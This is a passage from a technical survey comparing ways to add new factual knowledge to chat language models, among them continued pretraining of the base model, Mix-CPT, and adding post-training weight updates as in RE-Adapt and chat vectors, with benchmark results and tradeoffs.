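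| MixSD | Questions and answers; new answers written by the original model | Three, 1.7B to 8B | Invented facts about 50 or 175 entities; 4,326 general questions; 7 arithmetic rules |
| On-policy distillation | General prompts; the original model as teacher | One, 8B | One company's internal documents |

A company with only raw documents could most easily use DiSC or IKnow. If it already has good questions and answers, InstructReplay adds little preparation, though it doubles the number of examples in each training step. Writing the questions can be the harder part, because the model isn't taught facts that the questions miss. For the invented companies, GPT-4o answered 95.5% of test questions correctly from the facts that Knowledge-Instruct had extracted, compared with 98.4% from the full documents, so extraction lost little information there.

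The results do not show which method is best, because each study used different facts, models and tests. They also do not show whether any method lets a chat model match its base model, because no study trained the base model on the same facts. The largest model in the table has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chat models.

Most of the experiments also taught only one batch of facts, while a company that wants to keep its model current would have to repeat the process every few months. Even a loss of 2.4 points could become serious after ten updates if the losses added up. Thinking Machines suggests alternating between training on new documents and restoring chat skills, but its experiment covered only one cycle. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three tasks in turn, and it retained the earlier ones, but those tasks were skills rather than collections of facts.

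## Adding facts to the base model and then restoring chat behaviour

A developer who has the base model can train it on documents about the Tolvik Bridge, then turn it into an assistant by either repeating post-training or adding the weight changes from the original post-training. This avoids training the chat model on the documents, which matters because a chat model can learn new facts less readily and lose skills in the process. However, turning the base model into an assistant may weaken its knowledge of the new facts or restore only part of the chat behaviour.

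### Repeating all of post-training

The full route is continued pretraining, followed by SFT, preference tuning and any reinforcement learning. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues, 2024) estimates the compute this takes for Llama 3 8B. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the compute for a given model depends on the number of tokens. The paper estimates that Llama 3's instruction tuning used 25 million examples of 8,192 tokens, or about 205 billion tokens. By that estimate, repeating it would take 2,048 times as much compute as continued pretraining on 100 million tokens of news. The true ratio is probably much lower, because few examples are that long. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, the ratio would be 250.

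A smaller version of the full route takes modest compute. In *Soro*, Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) built a Tajik-language assistant from the 27B version of Gemma 3. Continued pretraining on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik text took about 48 hours on eight GPUs. SFT on 40,000 synthetic examples then took 16 hours on a single GPU.

Outsiders mainly lack the original post-training data, which the developers of Llama and Qwen do not publish. In *Mix-CPT*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) put the base version of Llama 3 8B through SFT and DPO with public data and no new documents. The resulting chat model averaged 55.9 across seven areas, compared with 65.0 for Meta's own chat model. For Qwen2 7B, the figures were 66.8 and 71.7. A company that repeats post-training with public data may therefore get a worse assistant even if the new facts do no harm.

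#### Learning knowledge and format separately

Usually, a model first memorizes documents, then learns during SFT and preference tuning both how to use that knowledge and how to answer in the expected format. Mix-CPT instead teaches the model to use the knowledge during continued pretraining. It mixes the documents with general instructions and good answers, removes the chat markers, and trains the base model on everything as plain text. A short round of SFT and DPO follows, using a small selection of the same examples in chat format. The model has already seen their content, so this round mainly teaches the format.

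Mix-CPT also limits forgetting by using the original base model as a teacher. At each token, it creates a training target by swapping the probabilities the teacher gives to its most likely token and to the correct one. For example, if the teacher gives "Meyer" 30% and "Marant" 0.1% after "the work of Ilse", the target gives "Marant" 30% and "Meyer" 0.1% and leaves the other tokens unchanged. In ordinary next-token training, the target is 100% for "Marant" and 0% for every other token. Mix-CPT combines the two losses, so the probability of the correct name still rises while the teacher-based loss preserves most of the original distribution.

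Jiang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2 7B on Wikipedia using both ordinary continued pretraining and Mix-CPT. Ordinary continued pretraining cut the base model's coding score from 60.0 to 29.5, while Mix-CPT raised it to 62.1. Mixing in the instructions without the teacher gave 58.7, so most of the difference between the two methods came from the mixture. After SFT and DPO, however, the ordinarily pretrained model scored 61.8 on coding, close to the Mix-CPT model's 64.7, so much of the loss was evidently easy to repair.

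The results on factual questions are less encouraging. For Qwen2, the score on Wikipedia-related questions was 28.1 after post-training without the extra documents, 30.3 with the ordinary full route and 34.6 with Mix-CPT. For Llama 3, the scores were 33.7, 28.3 and 33.2, so the documents did not help with either method. Meta's own chat model scored 47.0 without the extra documents. Both models had probably seen most of Wikipedia in pretraining, so this experiment gives little evidence about learning new facts.

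### Adding the old post-training update

Anyone with both the base and chat checkpoints can avoid repeating post-training. Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, subtract the base weights $\Phi$ from the chat weights $\Theta$ to get the post-training update, $\Delta = \Theta - \Phi$. They then train the base model on new documents, which gives a knowledge update $\Psi$, and combine the three:

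$$\Omega = \Phi + \alpha\Psi + \beta\Delta$$

The factor $\alpha$ scales the knowledge update, and $\beta$ scales the post-training update. The formula gives the original chat model when $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, and the base model after training on the documents when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. When both are 1, it adds the base model's knowledge update to the chat model, which is the same arithmetic as grafting and Shadow-FT.

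Suppose that one layer has only four weights, with these values:

$$\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & -0.20 \\ 0.10 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix},\quad \Psi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.02 & 0.08 \\ 0 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.06 \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting both factors to 1, and then both to 0.5, gives

$$\Omega_{1,1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.56 & -0.12 \\ 0.10 & 0.38 \end{pmatrix},\quad \Omega_{0.5,0.5} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.53 & -0.16 \\ 0.10 & 0.39 \end{pmatrix}$$

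Only training on the documents changed the top-right weight, so at full strength the combined model keeps all of that change. The two updates move the bottom-right weight in opposite directions, so it ends at 0.38, between the trained base model's 0.44 and the chat model's 0.34. If many important weights conflict in this way, the combined model may neither reproduce the facts nor behave like the chat model. Halving both factors keeps every weight closer to the base model but weakens the effects of both updates.

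#### Tests on news and unfamiliar documents

Fleshman and Van Durme tested the method on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They used DoRA, a variant of LoRA, to train each model on news articles from 2020, and asked questions without supplying the articles. An answer counted as correct if it contained the exact reference answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the news, then on unrelated questions from Natural Questions.

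| Model | Original chat model | Chat model trained directly | RE-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19 / 34 | 22 / 22 | 27 / 34 |
| Gemma 7B | 9 / 12 | 18 / 12 | 18 / 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 / 22 | 21 / 13 | 22 / 23 |

RE-Adapt's lead on questions about the news was five points for Llama and almost nothing for the other two models. Its lead on unrelated questions was larger, which again suggests that direct training harms a chat model's other abilities more than its ability to learn new facts. The models may also have seen some of the 2020 news in pretraining. On a second set of questions, chosen because GPT-4 could not answer them without outside information, no version got more than 6% right.

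The researchers set both factors to 0.5 after comparing scores on the question sets, so the method's reported results may be slightly too high. They found that lowering $\beta$ improved Llama's answers to unrelated questions without any new training. Some of RE-Adapt's lead may therefore come from weakening the effects of post-training, which made old knowledge easier to recall.

The trained base version of Llama answered only 3% of the news questions correctly, but combining the same knowledge update with part of the post-training update produced a model that answered 27% correctly. The trained chat model answered 22% correctly, so comparing only the two trained models could wrongly suggest that the base model had learned almost nothing.

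Jindal and colleagues tested whether the same arithmetic restores chat skills, using up to a billion tokens of news published between December 2023 and September 2024, chosen to be new to the models. They added the entire post-training update, which they call an instruction residual. Training the chat model directly on a billion tokens lowered its strict IFEval score from 35.3% to 22.6%, while training the base model and then adding the residual gave 37.5%. On school mathematics, the combined model scored 73.2% when a correct final number was accepted in any form, close to the original chat model's 75.1%. Under stricter formatting rules it scored 49.5%, below the directly trained model's 55.4%, so the residual had restored the mathematics but not the expected answer format. Jindal and colleagues did not test whether the models could recall the news.

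Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested recall in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on a document neither had seen, then added the full post-training update. The original chat models answered none of 60 questions about the document correctly, while both combined models answered 76.7% correctly. This shows that facts a base model learns can still appear in chat answers after the update is added. Some other skills declined, especially in the smaller model, whose score fell from 67.9 to 56.5 on a tool-use test and from 69.5 to 60.4 on a coding test. The larger model lost 4.4 points on tool use and about one on coding. The experiment covered only one document, and Cao and colleagues did not train the chat models on it for comparison.

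### How much of each update to keep

The best factors vary between studies. In the earliest of these methods, *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 13B continued pretraining in Traditional Chinese and then added the full difference between the original chat and base weights. GPT-4 rated the combined model's answers at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for a chat model that went through the same continued pretraining, followed by SFT in Chinese.

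Adding the post-training update to another Chinese version of Llama made it answer in English again, with only 21% of its replies to a set of safety prompts in Chinese. Halving the update solved the language problem but lowered the quality rating on general questions from 7.1 to 4.6. When the model had first been through SFT in Chinese, halving the update solved the problem without lowering the rating. A model that already has some chat training evidently needs less of the update.

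Halving both updates can also remove skills that came from post-training. When Ruan and colleagues applied RE-Adapt's factors of 0.5 to Llama 3.1 8B after training on mathematics problems, its average on five mathematics tests was 10.3, compared with 16.8 for the original chat model. Adding both updates at full strength gave 18.0. On medical questions, the original chat model averaged 62.6, the halved updates gave 63.1, and full strength gave 65.1. For Qwen2.5 7B, even full strength lowered the mathematics average from 41.3 to 38.0, while direct training lowered it to 21.2.

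#### Portuguese drilling reports

Guerra, Paes and colleagues varied only the strength of the knowledge update in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (November 2026). They used about 17,000 Portuguese reports on oil-well drilling to train two LoRA updates each for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, one on the chat version and one on the base version. They then applied both updates to the chat version at strengths from 0.1 to 1.

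For both models, the update trained on the base model did better than the one trained on the chat model at all five checkpoints, both at full strength and on average across the lower strengths. At full strength, the updates trained on the chat models left them worse at every checkpoint than they were before training. The updates from the base models also worked better at lower strengths. Qwen's best score was 71.9 at a strength of 0.3, against 68.8 at full strength, and Llama's was 68.5 at 0.4, against 63.2.

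This is one of the few direct comparisons between training the base model and training the chat model on the same documents. But it does not measure recall, because each test question came with the relevant part of a report. The score, BERTScore, measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, so a fluent answer with the wrong depth or date could still score well. Guerra and colleagues also used one learning rate throughout, and a smaller one might have suited the chat models better. The results are good evidence that direct training disturbed how the chat models answered, but weak evidence about which version learned more from the reports.

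#### The Tajik assistant

Liashkov and colleagues combined repeated post-training with weight mixing. After continued pretraining and their own SFT, they took a weighted average of the result and Google's original chat model. If $S$ is the update from their SFT, a mixture with 20% of the original chat weights is

$$0.2\,(\Phi + \Delta) + 0.8\,(\Phi + \Psi + S) = \Phi + 0.8\,\Psi + 0.8\,S + 0.2\,\Delta$$

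The mixture therefore keeps most of the Tajik training and adds a fifth of Google's post-training. On multiple-choice tests in Tajik, covering subjects such as history, literature and grammar, the original 12B chat model scored 50.4%, compared with 56.4% after the Tajik training and 58.2% after mixing. The corresponding scores for the 27B model were 55.8%, 62.3% and 63.8%. Most of the gain came from the Tajik training. The researchers tried shares of the original model from 5% to 90% and chose the one that scored best on these same tests, so the gain from mixing might be smaller on new questions.

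Researchers still use the scaled addition for other purposes. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) train base models on fiction, add an adjustable share of the post-training update, and then apply reinforcement learning to make the stories more varied.

The table puts the studies in terms of RE-Adapt's formula.

| Study | Knowledge update kept ($\alpha$) | Post-training update kept ($\beta$) | Test of new facts without documents |
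|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Li and colleagues | 1 | 1 or 0.5 | None |
| Fleshman and Van Durme | 0.5 | 0.5 | News from 2020 and a harder question set |
| Jindal and colleagues | 1 | 1 | None |
| Cao and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 60 questions about one document |
| Guerra and colleagues | 0.1 to 1 | 1 | None |
| Liashkov and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.2, plus 0.8 of their own SFT | Tajik school subjects, partly known before |

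### Why addition can work

It may seem odd that adding two sets of numbers can combine knowledge with behaviour. The explanation depends on the base and chat checkpoints lying close together. Let $f$ be some output of the model, such as the log-odds of "Marant" after a question about the bridge, and treat all the weights as one long list. For small updates, calculus gives

$$f(\Phi+\Psi+\Delta) - f(\Phi) \approx \bigl[f(\Phi+\Psi) - f(\Phi)\bigr] + \bigl[f(\Phi+\Delta) - f(\Phi)\bigr] + \Psi^{\top} H\,\Delta$$

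where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at the base weights. The first bracket is the effect of the documents alone, and the second is the effect of post-training alone. The last term is the interference between them. If it is small, the combined model gets nearly the full effect of both.

The formula also gives a reason for scaling. Setting both factors to 0.5 roughly halves each separate effect but cuts the interference to a quarter. This trade-off is worthwhile only when interference is large, which may partly explain why the best factors differ so much.

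Cao and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that interference is often small. First, post-training updates learned from different data are nearly orthogonal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two arbitrary directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal, and $H$ can still link orthogonal updates. Second, they predicted each combined model's benchmark scores by adding the gain from post-training to the new base model's score. The predictions explained over 99% of the variation in the real scores, but a close fit is partly to be expected because some benchmarks are much harder than others for every model.

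Fleshman and Van Durme also tried keeping only the strongest directions in each layer's post-training update, enough to cover half of its variation. For Llama 3, storing these directions took 19% as many numbers as the original model, and the combined model's score on the 2020 news fell by only one point. If chat behaviour depends on relatively few directions, a knowledge update is less likely to disturb them.

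### When addition should fail

The approximation gets worse as the updates grow. In the drilling study, Llama's scores at full strength tended to fall as training on the reports continued, while its average score at lower strengths stayed fairly stable. Long training on a large collection of documents is therefore riskier than a short update. To keep the assistant working, the trainer may have to give up some of what the base model learned.

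Even small updates can conflict if they change the same behaviour. The Chinese version of Llama that answered in English is a clear example, because continued pretraining and post-training had taught it different languages. News reports conflict with chat training mainly in style. A new fact about an unfamiliar bridge should cause less conflict than either of these, unless post-training has taught the model to say that it knows nothing after its cutoff. Restoring that habit could stop the model from stating the fact.

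Long reinforcement learning might move the chat model so far from its base that adding the base model's update no longer works. The evidence is mixed. Adding the update to the final OLMo-3 chat model had much less effect than training that model directly. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has also been through large-scale reinforcement learning, the two methods had about the same effect on belief. A long run of reinforcement learning can also move the weights less than a short run of SFT at a high learning rate. Before training, a developer can measure how far the weights have moved by comparing the size of the post-training update with the size of the base weights, though no study has established a safe limit.

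The method requires the matching base weights, which some developers of open models never release. Changing the vocabulary also causes trouble because it changes the shape of the layers that read and write tokens. Huang, Li and colleagues had to leave those layers out when they added a post-training update to a Chinese version of Mistral. Model size may also matter. Jindal and colleagues exchanged post-training updates between successive versions of the same model, which worked well for Llama models with 8 billion parameters but barely improved on the base models for Qwen models with 1.5 billion.

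### Choosing a route

A laboratory that has its own post-training data can train the base model on new documents and then repeat post-training, ideally with some instructions mixed into the documents as in Mix-CPT. This gives it the most control and lets it check at each stage whether the model has retained the facts. Adding an existing post-training update to the new base model is a useful stopgap. Cao and colleagues added Llama 3's post-training update to the newer Llama 3.1 70B base model and got about 95% of the performance of Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model. The shortfall was larger where Meta had improved its post-training. On competition mathematics, for example, the combined model scored 49.8 and Meta's scored 66.2.

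A company using open weights usually can't reproduce the original post-training, so addition is the natural first choice if the base model is public. The company can train the base model on varied documents about the new facts, add the update to the chat model at full strength, and then try lower values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each new pair of values requires more tests but no more training. The company should choose the values on one set of questions and report results on another, and the tests should cover instruction following and tool use as well as the facts. Training the chat model directly is also a useful comparison. It produced stronger belief than grafting in Nutter and colleagues' false-fact experiment, and distillation or replay can limit the damage from direct training.

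Someone who has only a fine-tuning service cannot add or subtract weights, so they can change the model only by training the chat model on questions and answers about the new facts, mixed with general prompts and the original model's replies to them. For many uses, it is better to leave the weights alone and supply the documents in the prompt. When Fleshman and Van Durme used a keyword search to put one news article in the prompt, the original Llama 3 chat model answered 54% of the questions correctly, twice as many as RE-Adapt did without an article in the prompt.
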